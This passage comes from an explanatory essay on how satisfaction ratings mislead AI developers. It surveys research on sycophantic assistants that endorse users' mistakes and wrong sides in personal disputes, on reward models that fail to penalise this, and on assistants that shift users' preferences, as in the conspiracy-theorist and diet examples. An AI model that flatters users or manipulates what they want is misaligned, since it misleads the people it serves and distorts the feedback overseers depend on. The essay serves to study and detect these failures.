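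When users act on an answer, the result often makes them reconsider. People who had sent Claude's wording to a partner or relative wrote things like "it wasn't me". A false belief may never lead to such a result, or the user may explain the result away. Most of the people who acted on false beliefs kept believing them, although some had lost money or damaged relationships. If the bookkeeper sends her manager a furious email that Claude drafted and gets a formal warning, she may return and tap thumbs down. If she only concludes that her manager is a bully, she will see any coldness from the manager the following week as proof.

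A developer who searches for regret will therefore find advice that visibly backfired but miss false beliefs that users still hold after acting on them. The missed cases are probably more common. In the December sample, signs of an adopted false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and signs of distorted action in 0.018%, or about 270. Both figures are probably too low, because many users never return to the conversation to describe what happened.

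The method itself produces part of the contrast, though. Remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" were treated as a sign that a user had adopted a false belief, and users who write that will probably also tap thumbs up, while those who write "you made me do stupid things" probably won't. The ratings therefore can't show what share of misled users come to regret it.

Differences between users may also explain why potentially distorting conversations got higher ratings. People who confide in Claude about their marriage may like it more than people who use it to fix spreadsheets, and might have given a thumbs up to a franker answer too. Sharma and colleagues had no ratings of alternative answers to the same messages, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. They found the same pattern within every topic, so the result isn't just an effect of coding failures lowering the average, but differences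 between users who discuss the same topic could still explain it.

The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. One possibility they suggest is that as models improve, users have fewer plain failures to report, so emotionally charged conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. If so, thumbs data from a better model need closer checking for this problem.

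### What the reward model did

To see whether this approval carries over into training, Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that might tempt an assistant into one of the distortions. To find the most tempting, the researchers had Haiku 4.5 answer them under instructions to behave badly, and kept the 360 that most reliably produced bad answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 ordinary answers to each, and Opus judged whether each answer supported the distortion. The researchers then selected the answer with the highest reward-model score from increasingly large sets. As the sets grew, the share of selected answers that supported the distortion should have risen if the reward model scored such answers higher than others, and fallen if it scored them lower.

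The reward model did not much raise or lower the share of answers that confirmed users' mistakes. This is better than the thumbs data would lead us to expect, since a reward model that simply copied users' approval might well have raised the share. But better answers were often available, and the reward model didn't reliably choose them. A developer can't count on ordinary reward training to stop a model from confirming users' mistakes if something else in the training encourages it.

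The judge also sometimes graded near-identical answers differently, and this noise would hide any modest preference in the reward model. In other cases it passed an answer because the assistant had added a phrase like "but you know best" to the same advice. The 360 prompts were artificial, so we can't use the test to estimate how often the reward model goes wrong in normal use.

### Advice about personal conflicts

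Experiments can compare different answers given to similar people, which Anthropic's ratings do not. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three such experiments with 2,405 American participants. They also tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

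In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The first (804 people) also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The second (801 people) varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight turns. The table gives the effect of an endorsing reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

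| Participants' judgement | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return to this adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Trust also rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Neither a warm tone nor knowing that the adviser was an AI made a detectable difference to how right people felt.

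Participants often described the flattering models as fair or objective. According to Stanford (2026), Cheng's university, the models seldom told users outright that they were right. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and the model called this "unconventional" but driven by "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship. A filter that searches for compliments or exclamation marks would miss that answer.

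The live chat is the closest to ordinary use and had the smallest effects. It is also the hardest case in which to establish that participants were mistaken, because nobody independent decided who had been at fault. In a 2025 preprint of the same work, the researchers explain that they deliberately looked for ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have been right, in which case the critical model misled them.

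Cheng and colleagues also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition. They had found that people tended to read neutral replies as mild endorsement. The half-point gain in quality may therefore arise partly because participants marked down replies that criticised them. The researchers also did not follow up to see who apologised in real life. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither kind of advice changed how participants behaved when an incentive was at stake, which is a reason for caution about stated intentions.

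In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Meng accepted that the experiments show cause and effect but questioned the method and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues conceded in their reply that any single human standard of comparison is imperfect, since people use an assistant as an editor, a helper and an outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and the result held when they replaced Reddit users with paid crowdworkers. It is still unknown whether close friends would have sided with the writer as often as the models did. Meng's disagreement with Cheng and colleagues is about how sycophantic the models are and does not affect the findings on participants' ratings.

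### Is it flattery that people like, or correction that they dislike?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary assistant, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments lacked. They tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy first, one to be gently agreeable, and one to agree even when that meant getting the facts wrong, while the ordinary one had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most agreeable one 8.7%.

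About 200 people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. The accuracy-first version scored lower on respect and satisfaction than the other three, but the two agreeable versions did no better than the ordinary one.

So extra flattery may raise approval very little, while independence lowers it. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so the studies could easily have missed a small benefit from flattery. The ordinary version was also fairly sycophantic already, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test.

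However, the low ratings for the accuracy-first version don't show that participants were poor judges. The question of a four-day week has no correct answer, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version participants used, so those who preferred a pleasanter assistant may have given up nothing on these tasks.

People also seem to know roughly what they are choosing. In one experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. A developer might learn much more by asking about understanding and usefulness separately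 than by collecting a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### From annotators' choices to flattery

The idea that human feedback teaches models to flatter goes back largely to 2023, when Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that five leading assistants tended to shift towards the user's view when the prompt hinted at a belief or challenged a correct answer. They then examined human preference data and found that annotators, and the reward models trained on their choices, often favoured a sycophantic answer over a truthful correction (*Sweet Talkers*, 2026).

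In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) distinguished agreeing with a user who is right, which is good service, from agreeing with one who is mistaken. Most earlier work had not made this distinction. To make it, they graded the user's claim as well as the answer in three public collections of human choices.

In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers playing the part of users preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In Chatbot Arena, the figures were 28.4% and 19.8%. In Community Alignment, a Meta dataset for studying diverse values across five countries, they were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user's claim was valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches flattery.

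That conclusion is fair for the data as a whole but less reassuring for satisfaction ratings. Chatbot Arena is the only one of the three datasets in which ordinary users judged answers to their own questions. When Arena users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The same margin was 3.4 points among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Arena's overall margin rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes questions to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while HH-RLHF's fell. People with more invested in an answer seem more drawn to agreement.

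Training can magnify even a weak preference, as with the compliment in the jumper example. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In the Bradley-Terry model, 59% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.36. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy would then favour the agreeable answer by about 35 to 1. This is an upper-end illustration, because it attributes the entire difference to agreeableness and real training stops well short of the optimum. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the choices in these datasets but didn't train a model on them.

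Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking criteria for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one small Llama model on its criteria and another on criteria favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the original values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was modest but appeared for all 20 values, though they chose these values because they expected them to cause problems.

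### How sycophantic models are in 2026

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit undeserved agreement from an assistant, and sent them to 14 models. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some of Anthropic's Claude models near the bottom. This spread suggests that training on human judgements doesn't inevitably produce sycophancy, but the companies don't disclose enough about their training to show why the rates differ.

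The newest models in the test were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have released stronger ones since. Sycophancy seems to be declining overall. Anthropic reports a decline from one generation of its models to the next, and OpenAI reported a similar fall after it withdrew its April 2025 update. But Naveed and Fain's figures show that GPT-5.4-mini, a fairly recent small model, still often gave way under pressure.

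Information about the user can also make an assistant more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by seven percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else had almost no effect. Developers who add a memory feature should therefore repeat their sycophancy tests with memory switched on.

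Models also agreed more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement. Without a profile, the average rate was 34% for these users and 14% for users who seemed open to it. Human choices also showed a stronger preference for validation when the user seemed closed to disagreement. A thumbs up from a user who asked only to be told they were right therefore deserves a closer look than most.

### Telling deserved agreement from undeserved

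The first step is to assess the user's claim independently of the assistant's answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a language model as a grader, which sorts claims into seven classes, including valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and unverifiable. Matters of faith and values have their own class, so that the grader doesn't mark a religious belief as a factual error. The grader then classifies the answer, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags it only if the claim needed a correction that the answer didn't give. It matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, and did about equally well on 99 harder, unseen examples. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) describes a simpler version of this idea in a test called SycEval, which separates agreement that leads to correct answers from agreement that leads to errors.

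Once the claims are graded, the developer can compare how often mistaken users approve of right and wrong replies, as with questions that have known answers. If 80% approve of replies that agree with them and 35% approve of replies that correct them, training on their ratings will teach the assistant to go along with mistakes. Ideally, the developer would write both replies to the same message and choose at random which one each user sees. Otherwise, the users who were corrected may differ from those who weren't, which is the weakness in Anthropic's data.

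The bookkeeper's quarrel is harder to check because no reference work records who was at fault. The developer can retell the conflict from the manager's side and see whether the answer changes. Naveed and Fain used such paired accounts to count how often an assistant cleared both parties. If the assistant tells the bookkeeper that her manager is a bully and tells the manager that the bookkeeper is insubordinate, its agreement depends on who is asking, and her thumbs up isn't evidence that it judged the quarrel correctly. The test can mislead, though, because a retelling can add or drop facts, and both people may have behaved reasonably.

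A grader can fail some answers without settling who was right. The assistant had heard only the bookkeeper's side of one argument, which isn't enough to establish that her manager is a bully, even if that is true. A grader can flag any confident verdict on the character or motives of someone who isn't in the conversation. It should not flag an answer that tells the bookkeeper her anger is understandable, because she deserves that much agreement whoever started the argument.

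## Finding approval that reflects a lack of options

The man whose landlord kept his deposit knew the assistant's paragraph was vague. He gave it five stars because he can't afford a lawyer and nobody else had offered him as much help. Logs and fact-checks wouldn't reveal a fault in his rating, but a developer who concludes from it that tenants like vague paragraphs will build an assistant that serves them poorly.

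A tenant who rates an assistant's answer highly might have had few options for several reasons. The rating screen may have offered only poor answers, his circumstances may leave him with little help besides the assistant, or the assistant may have narrowed what he thinks to ask for. A developer can quickly add a better answer to the screen but can't provide every tenant with a lawyer, so it matters which reason explains the rating.

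### When the screen offers only poor answers

Researchers often assume that people choose an option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, a number for how much they value it. If $C$ is the option set and $u(c)$ the utility of option $c$, then

$$P(c\mid C)=\frac{e^{u(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{u(c')}}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a tenant values no answer at 0, a poor answer at 1 and a good answer at 3. If he can choose only between the poor answer and no answer, he takes the poor answer with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 73%. If the good answer is also available, that probability falls to $e/(1+e+e^3)$, or 11%, even though he still values the poor answer at 1.

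A learner that is wrong about which options a person considered will misinterpret their choice. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design caught their eye. The shopper never noticed a cheaper, duller packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

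The same thing can happen with the tenants if the screen offered only the poor answer or nothing, but the developer believes that they could also have chosen the good one. Suppose the developer compares the truth with a false theory in which tenants like vagueness, so that the poor answer is worth 3 and the good one 1. With the options the developer assumes, a tenant would pick the poor answer with probability 11% under the truth and 84% under the false theory. Each tenant who picks it therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the false theory by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and five of them multiply the odds by about 22,000. Tenants who choose nothing don't correct the error, because that choice has the same 4% probability under both theories.

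A developer who knows the real option set learns much less from each pick. The probability that a tenant picks the poor answer is then 73% under the true theory and 95% under the false one, so a pick multiplies the odds for the false theory by only 1.3. About a quarter of tenants choose nothing, and each of them multiplies the odds for the true theory by 5.7. With more data, this developer converges on the truth, while the developer who doesn't know the option set becomes more certain that tenants like vague answers.

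A developer can also make errors by assuming that users have fewer options than they do. Suppose a free advice clinic gives tenants the good answer, but the developer doesn't know the clinic exists. Only 11% of tenants now use the assistant's poor answer. If the developer assumes that the other 89% preferred no help at all, the poor answer's estimated utility is $\log(0.114/0.886)$, about −2. The developer would conclude that the answer is worse than no help, although tenants value it at 1.

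Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations where a person showed a robot a route across a grid with patches of lava. The robot inferred from the route how much the person minded lava and long journeys. The researchers then measured *regret*, which is how much worse the robot did by the person's true values than if it had known which routes the person could have shown.

Median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a typical mistake about the option set did no harm. But average regret was 0.23 when the robot imagined extra routes, including one better than any the person had. When it also overlooked some routes that the person did have, the average was 2.06 and the worst case 24.7. In one example, the person had only terrible routes and showed the less terrible one. That route was the longest the robot had considered and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that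 the person liked long routes and lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large option set when in doubt, because this makes the worst error less likely, but that advice is doubtful for satisfaction ratings. In their simulations, assuming a large set tended to help when the person had the best option. The tenants didn't have it, and the developer came to believe they liked vagueness by assuming they had turned down a good answer. The simulations also used randomly drawn option sets and only 24 cases for each kind of error, so a chatbot's developer can't use their averages to predict how much harm to expect.

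When an application shows two answers side by side, the developer knows which answers the user compared. The Bradley-Terry loss handles this comparison correctly, and the only danger is that someone later treats the winner as a good answer. A "neither of these helps" button reduces that danger by fixing a zero point on the utility scale. With the utilities above, 16% of tenants would press it when both answers are poor and 2% when both are good. Single ratings are harder to interpret because the user compares the answer with something the developer never sees.

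### When the user has little other help

The button doesn't help much if the user has no alternative to the assistant. In one model, a user approves of an answer $y$ with probability $\sigma\big(u(y)-u_0\big)$, where $u_0$ is the utility of the best help available elsewhere. The table applies this model to the poor answer, worth 1, and the good one, worth 3.

| Best help available elsewhere | Approve the poor answer | Approve the good answer | Difference |
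|---|---|---|---|
| Good professional advice ($u_0=3$) | 12% | 50% | 38 points |
| None ($u_0=0$) | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| Harmful advice ($u_0=-2$) | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

Tenants in all three rows have all the facts and agree about how good each answer is, yet their approval of the poor answer ranges from 12% to 95%. A developer whose users mostly have no alternative will therefore get very high ratings for mediocre work.

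The good answer still ranks first in every row, because the tenant's alternatives are the same whichever answer he gets. But its lead shrinks from 38 points to 4 as his alternatives get worse. If the reward is the predicted approval rate, a small bonus for brevity or cheerfulness could outweigh the difference between good and poor advice. Users with the fewest options would be the most likely to get worse answers. A developer can avoid this problem by using log-odds as the reward, because in this model the log-odds gap between the two answers is 2 in every row. Real star ratings have a ceiling, however, so someone who has given five stars to a vague paragraph can't rate a better answer higher.

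### Preferences that adapt to circumstances

The tenant still wants a lawyer and would say so if asked, but people may also stop wanting what they can't have. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), a book titled after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If justice means satisfying people's wants, keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't harm him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

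Elster raised two objections to utilitarian theories that aim at satisfying wants. The first is that if preferences adapt without limit, anything will satisfy them, so the theory can't be used to choose between options. The second is that the fox in the fable, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, would still be better off with them. The first objection also applies to training. If users became content with whatever an assistant gave them, every version would earn the same ratings and a reward model would have nothing to learn from.

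Elster was concerned with adjustments people make without being aware of them. A fox who deliberately learned to like fruit on lower branches would be planning sensibly. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, the philosopher Jessica Begon reports Martha Nussbaum's reply that too many ordinary preferences form unconsciously for unawareness to be a useful test. Most adults have given up a childhood ambition without noticing why, and nobody concludes from this that those adults secretly dislike their jobs. Begon prefers Ben Colburn's test, which asks whether the preference could survive if the person knew its real cause. The fox could no longer dismiss the grapes as sour if he knew he did so only because they were out of reach.

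Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty, arguing that people in lasting hardship may "take pleasures in the small mercies" and report more satisfaction than their lives seem to warrant. He argued in 2002 that deprived people also under-report illness, which makes their accounts of their health misleading. *In general, how do you feel today?*, a review of self-rated health among older people in India, calls this view influential but adds that people's perceptions matter in themselves, because they largely determine who seeks care.

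The evidence on Sen's health claim is mixed. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* finds no statistically significant difference in how wealth groups valued health, and cites Indian research in which poorer people were more likely to report illness. A developer therefore can't assume that a user's contentment reflects a lack of options just because the user is poor.

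Nussbaum still thought that some preferences were a bad basis for public policy, including some of women's preferences about their own lives. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she proposes that governments secure certain central capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be something, and leave people free not to use them. That freedom limits the paternalism, though she accepts that her list of capabilities goes against what many women have said they want. An assistant could similarly offer the tenant a fuller answer or the number of an advice clinic, and leave him free to ignore either.

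Serene Khader gave a more cautious definition in 2011. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, it formed under conditions that don't support flourishing, and the person might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Unlike Elster, she doesn't require the preference to be irrational or unconscious. She also thinks people rarely give up on their own good altogether. Someone may accept bad treatment in one part of life and resist it in another.

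Khader warns outsiders against treating a choice as a settled preference when the person is only making the best of a bad situation. This applies to the deposit case, where the tenant's five stars show that he prefers a vague paragraph to nothing, but not how he would rank it against a lawyer's letter. Khader also describes how outsiders mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation and overlook trade-offs. For example, a woman who risks HIV infection by not insisting on a condom may value her health highly but depend on her husband's income. The reviewer finds these warnings illuminating but asks why Khader calls a preference adaptive at all when the person is choosing rationally under bad conditions.

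### When outsiders misjudge contentment

The strongest case for taking contentment at face value comes from disability. Disabled people on average rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Many non-disabled people find this so surprising that researchers call it the disability paradox. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that explaining these reports away as adaptation assumes what it is supposed to prove.

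Begon's review, *Elizabeth Barnes, The Minority Body* (2018), sets out the argument that to call a preference adaptive in Sen's and Nussbaum's sense, we need reason to think both that the person's options were limited and that what they came to prefer is worse. Limited options aren't enough, since everyone's body limits what they can do. Men can't give birth, for example, but we don't discount their satisfaction with their lives for that reason. If we call disabled people's preferences adaptive because we already believe that disability is bad, their testimony can never change our minds.

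A developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a woman who has waited a year for a therapist says she no longer wants one, because the companion chatbot she talks to every evening suits her better. Like the fox, she may have stopped wanting what she couldn't get. She may also have disliked therapy when she tried it, or want someone to talk to at two in the morning, which few therapists offer. A developer who dismisses her rating on the assumption that a chatbot can't be as good as a therapist won't find out which explanation is right.

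Begon accepts much of this but worries about the opposite mistake. If nobody ever questions contentment, mistreatment goes unnoticed because "no one complains". She proposes asking what a preference is supposed to be evidence of. People can reliably judge what is good for them in their circumstances without being a reliable guide to what they are owed. For example, a disabled student may sensibly turn down a university that makes no provision for disability. That choice serves the student's interests, but it doesn't show that the university has done enough.

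This distinction applies well to ratings. The tenant's five stars are accurate as a judgment that the paragraph was the best help he could get that day, but they are a poor guide to what kind of paragraph the developer should train the assistant to write. The developer can recognize this without calling him irrational or his preferences defective. The developer also should not delete his rating as a mistake, because it is good evidence that even vague legal help is worth something to people who have none.

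Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, brought adaptive preferences into the debate about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He objects to the proposal that AI should do what people's behaviour reveals they prefer, because people sometimes prefer things that harm them and some of their preferences are about controlling or hurting others. He adds that preferences can be adaptive, meaning that people who have had few opportunities may want less because they believe they are entitled to no more. An AI that follows preferences could then act on data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination".

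Gabriel shows that following preferences isn't enough, but he doesn't show how much of the data is unreliable. He cites Sen for the claim about adaptation, though the health studies give reason to doubt that it is as general as Sen supposed. Gabriel considers correcting preferences for missing information and poor reasoning, then basing AI on people's interests, before settling on shared moral principles. More information would do little for the tenant, who already knows that his answer is vague, and defining his good as what he would want with full information still wouldn't get him a lawyer.

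These questions probably matter most for companion chatbots. If the heaviest users turn to a chatbot because they have few people to talk to, their satisfaction ratings partly reflect loneliness. The product has also helped create the shortage of companionship it relieves if these users let friendships lapse because the chatbot is easier company.

### When the assistant changes what users want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies assistants whose actions affect the preferences by which users later judge them. In one example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. Because its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant learns that soothing her health worries works better than encouraging her to keep to her diet. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her final rating is sincere, like the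 fox's opinion of the grapes, but here the assistant caused the change in her preferences.

To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the user's state of mind, $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Number the assistant's actions from 0, and write $\theta_k$ for the user's state at the time of action $k$ and $v_k(\theta)$ for the score that a user in state $\theta$ gives to that action. Since $\theta$ can change along the way, the developer has to choose whose judgement counts. The user could judge each step at the time, or judge all of them at the end, after $H$ steps:

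$$U_{\text{real-time}}=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}v_k(\theta_k),\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}v_k(\theta_H)$$

The paper's example is Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but likes the later ones, which score 100 each. With real-time judgement, the totals after one, two and three steps are −100, 0 and 100, so if leaving him alone scores zero, a system that plans at least three steps ahead converts him. If only Bob's final judgement counts, one step is enough, because he is already a believer when he judges the first theory.

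Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to the second objective because people judge an answer after reading it. The comparison is loose, since one answer about a deposit is unlikely to change much about what a tenant wants from life, and the paid annotators they have in mind usually have nothing at stake. The comparison fits better when someone rates an assistant after months of daily use.

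Judging outcomes by the user's original preferences doesn't solve the problem. A tenant who initially expected little would go on getting little, even if he later came to hope for more. This objective can even lead people to abandon their original preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. If an assistant served his original ambition, he would come to wish it hadn't.

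Shortening the system's planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and erodes trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will favour it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged influence people might object to or was too cautious. The most cautious objective permits an assistant only if every version of the user would consider it at least as good as having no assistant. In Bob's case, the assistant can only do nothing, because that is the only option both the believer and the sceptic would accept.

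These toy examples use invented numbers. They show that an incentive exists but don't measure how strongly real assistants respond to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides some experimental evidence, reporting that assistants that seek a relationship with the user are most appealing in single interactions, when developers usually collect preferences. Choices about an assistant's personality could also lead users to see it as a friend instead of a tool and increase their later demand for AI companionship. A developer who measured that demand would partly be measuring the product's own effect.

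An assistant can also narrow people's options without changing their tastes. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), AI agents chose between pairs of Facebook pages on behalf of 1,000 users. Each user had already liked both pages, but the agents tended to pick the more popular one. The effect was small for a generic agent (0.21 standard deviations) and smaller for one personalised to the user (0.08). If assistants similarly drop unusual options from shortlists, one might suggest that a tenant write to his landlord and never mention a little-known dispute service. The tenant would then rate the suggestion without knowing that the service was an option.

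Telling him about the service would correct that one rating, but habits are harder to correct. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, so repeated requests for the same thing don't prove an independent preference for it. If the assistant has answered every housing question with a polite letter, the tenant may now ask for polite letters, and his requests look like evidence that he wants them. The effect doesn't necessarily grow over time, since other experiences can weaken it.

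*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn from new preference data while their output influences the people who supply it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that personalisation may make this worse by aiming at what a user wanted in the past. Retraining on fresh ratings is therefore a weak safeguard, because the ratings come from people who have grown used to the assistant.

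Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that people largely construct their preferences through interaction, so no assistant can leave them untouched. They propose limits on the influence instead. Let $\pi$ be the assistant's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy, such as one that intervenes as little as possible. The developer estimates the user's expected state of mind at each step under both, measures the distance $d$ between the two estimates, and keeps the total within a budget $B$:

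$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B$$

A second limit caps the change in any one step. Kanwal and Tran also want an assistant to keep a person's future options open when it is unsure what that person values.

The budget rule protects adaptive preferences along with all the others. An assistant changes a tenant's preferences whether it revives his hope of getting his money back or talks him out of trying. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Someone then has to judge which changes are improvements, and Khader wants people to make that judgement together with those affected. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the budget and the baseline open, and they tested none of this on users.

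### Adding an option and asking again

A developer can look for approval that reflects a lack of options by showing users a better answer. Randomly chosen tenants would see the vague paragraph next to a full answer that explains the deadline for returning a deposit and how to make a claim. The added answer should be one the assistant could learn to write. Tenants may love a letter from an expensive lawyer, but the developer can act on that only if the assistant can produce something similar.

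The share who choose the vague paragraph should fall sharply even if nobody's preferences have adapted, as it did from 73% to 11% in the calculation. The developer should therefore also ask tenants to rate each answer separately. Suppose they give the vague paragraph 4.6 stars when they see it alone and 2.9 when they see it beside the full answer. That drop means their earlier standard depended on what they had seen. Some of the drop may be due to contrast, because almost anything looks worse next to something excellent. Asking "Do you know what to do next?" helps, since their reply should depend less on what else is on the screen.

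It is better to ask new participants than those who have already picked an answer. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when they had no strong preference to begin with. A tenant who has picked one of two vague paragraphs may like it more because they picked it.

### Comparing users with and without access

The developer could also compare how people with and without other sources of help rate the same answers. If only those with other help are critical, the other group's high ratings probably reflect a lack of alternatives. Users would have to say what help they have, because an assistant that guessed from their wealth or neighbourhood would repeat the outsiders' mistake.

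That difference wouldn't show that anyone's preferences had adapted. In the earlier table, 12% of tenants with good professional advice approved of the poor answer, compared with 73% of those with no other help, even though all of them valued it equally. Tenants who have lawyers are also richer and may have more complicated disputes. A fairer test would give free sessions with a housing adviser to a random half of the tenants who want them, then ask everyone to rate a new set of answers.

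Some people will try the alternative and still prefer the assistant. Their contentment should count in full because it has persisted after exposure to better conditions, which is the test in Khader's definition. It would be fair to treat the woman with the companion chatbot the same way. If she sees a good therapist for two months and goes back to the chatbot, the developer no longer has reason to suspect that she prefers it only for lack of options.

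### Asking what the user would have chosen

An easier method is to add a question after the rating: "If you could have talked to a housing adviser today for free, would you have done that instead?" The tenant with the deposit would give five stars and say yes. His rating would accurately reflect the best help available to him, and his second answer would show the developer that this help fell short of what he wanted. Begon's disabled student likewise turned down the university that exists but still wants an accessible one.

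A user who gives five stars and says no is harder to interpret. The assistant may have told him everything he needed, or he may believe that advisers don't bother with people like him. Begon describes people who have absorbed such beliefs so completely that they would not want the better option even if offered it. Asking why will separate some of these cases, since one user may answer "I got what I needed" and another "they never help people like me." But hypothetical answers are a rough guide, as participants' written instructions were in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment. Where much depends on the answer, the developer should make some users a real offer and see who accepts.

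None of these questions will detect a user whose expectations the assistant itself has lowered. To detect this effect, the developer needs a comparison group that has used a different version of the assistant. One version could routinely mention a further route, such as the dispute service, while the other answers as usual. After two months, the developer would compare what each group asks for in new conversations. If the users who heard about other routes now ask for more, the assistant was partly responsible for the other group's modest requests. The better-informed users may well give lower ratings, because they now know what a good answer looks like. In that case, a developer who chose between the versions on ratings alone would keep the one that mentions less.

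## Asking users again after outcomes or reflection

A developer who doubts a rating can try to get a better-informed one. The traveller who was told she needed no visa would have judged that answer accurately after the airline turned her away. But the developer would have had to wait three weeks, contact her again and hope she replied. So researchers have also tried showing raters simulated outcomes and helping people judge an answer before they rate it.

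### Simulating the outcome

In *RLHS*, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton University note that advice often helps or harms people only through what they do with it. Someone who rates such advice immediately has to predict the outcome, and the advice has just influenced that prediction.

Write $s$ for the facts that determine how things turn out, $a(y)$ for what the user does after reading answer $y$, and $U(s,a)$ for how good the result is for the user. Write $b(s\mid y)$ for the probability that the user gives to $s$ after reading the answer. The *foresight value* of the answer is the result the user expects:

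$$V_{\text{fore}}(y)=\sum_s b(s\mid y)\,U\big(s,a(y)\big)$$

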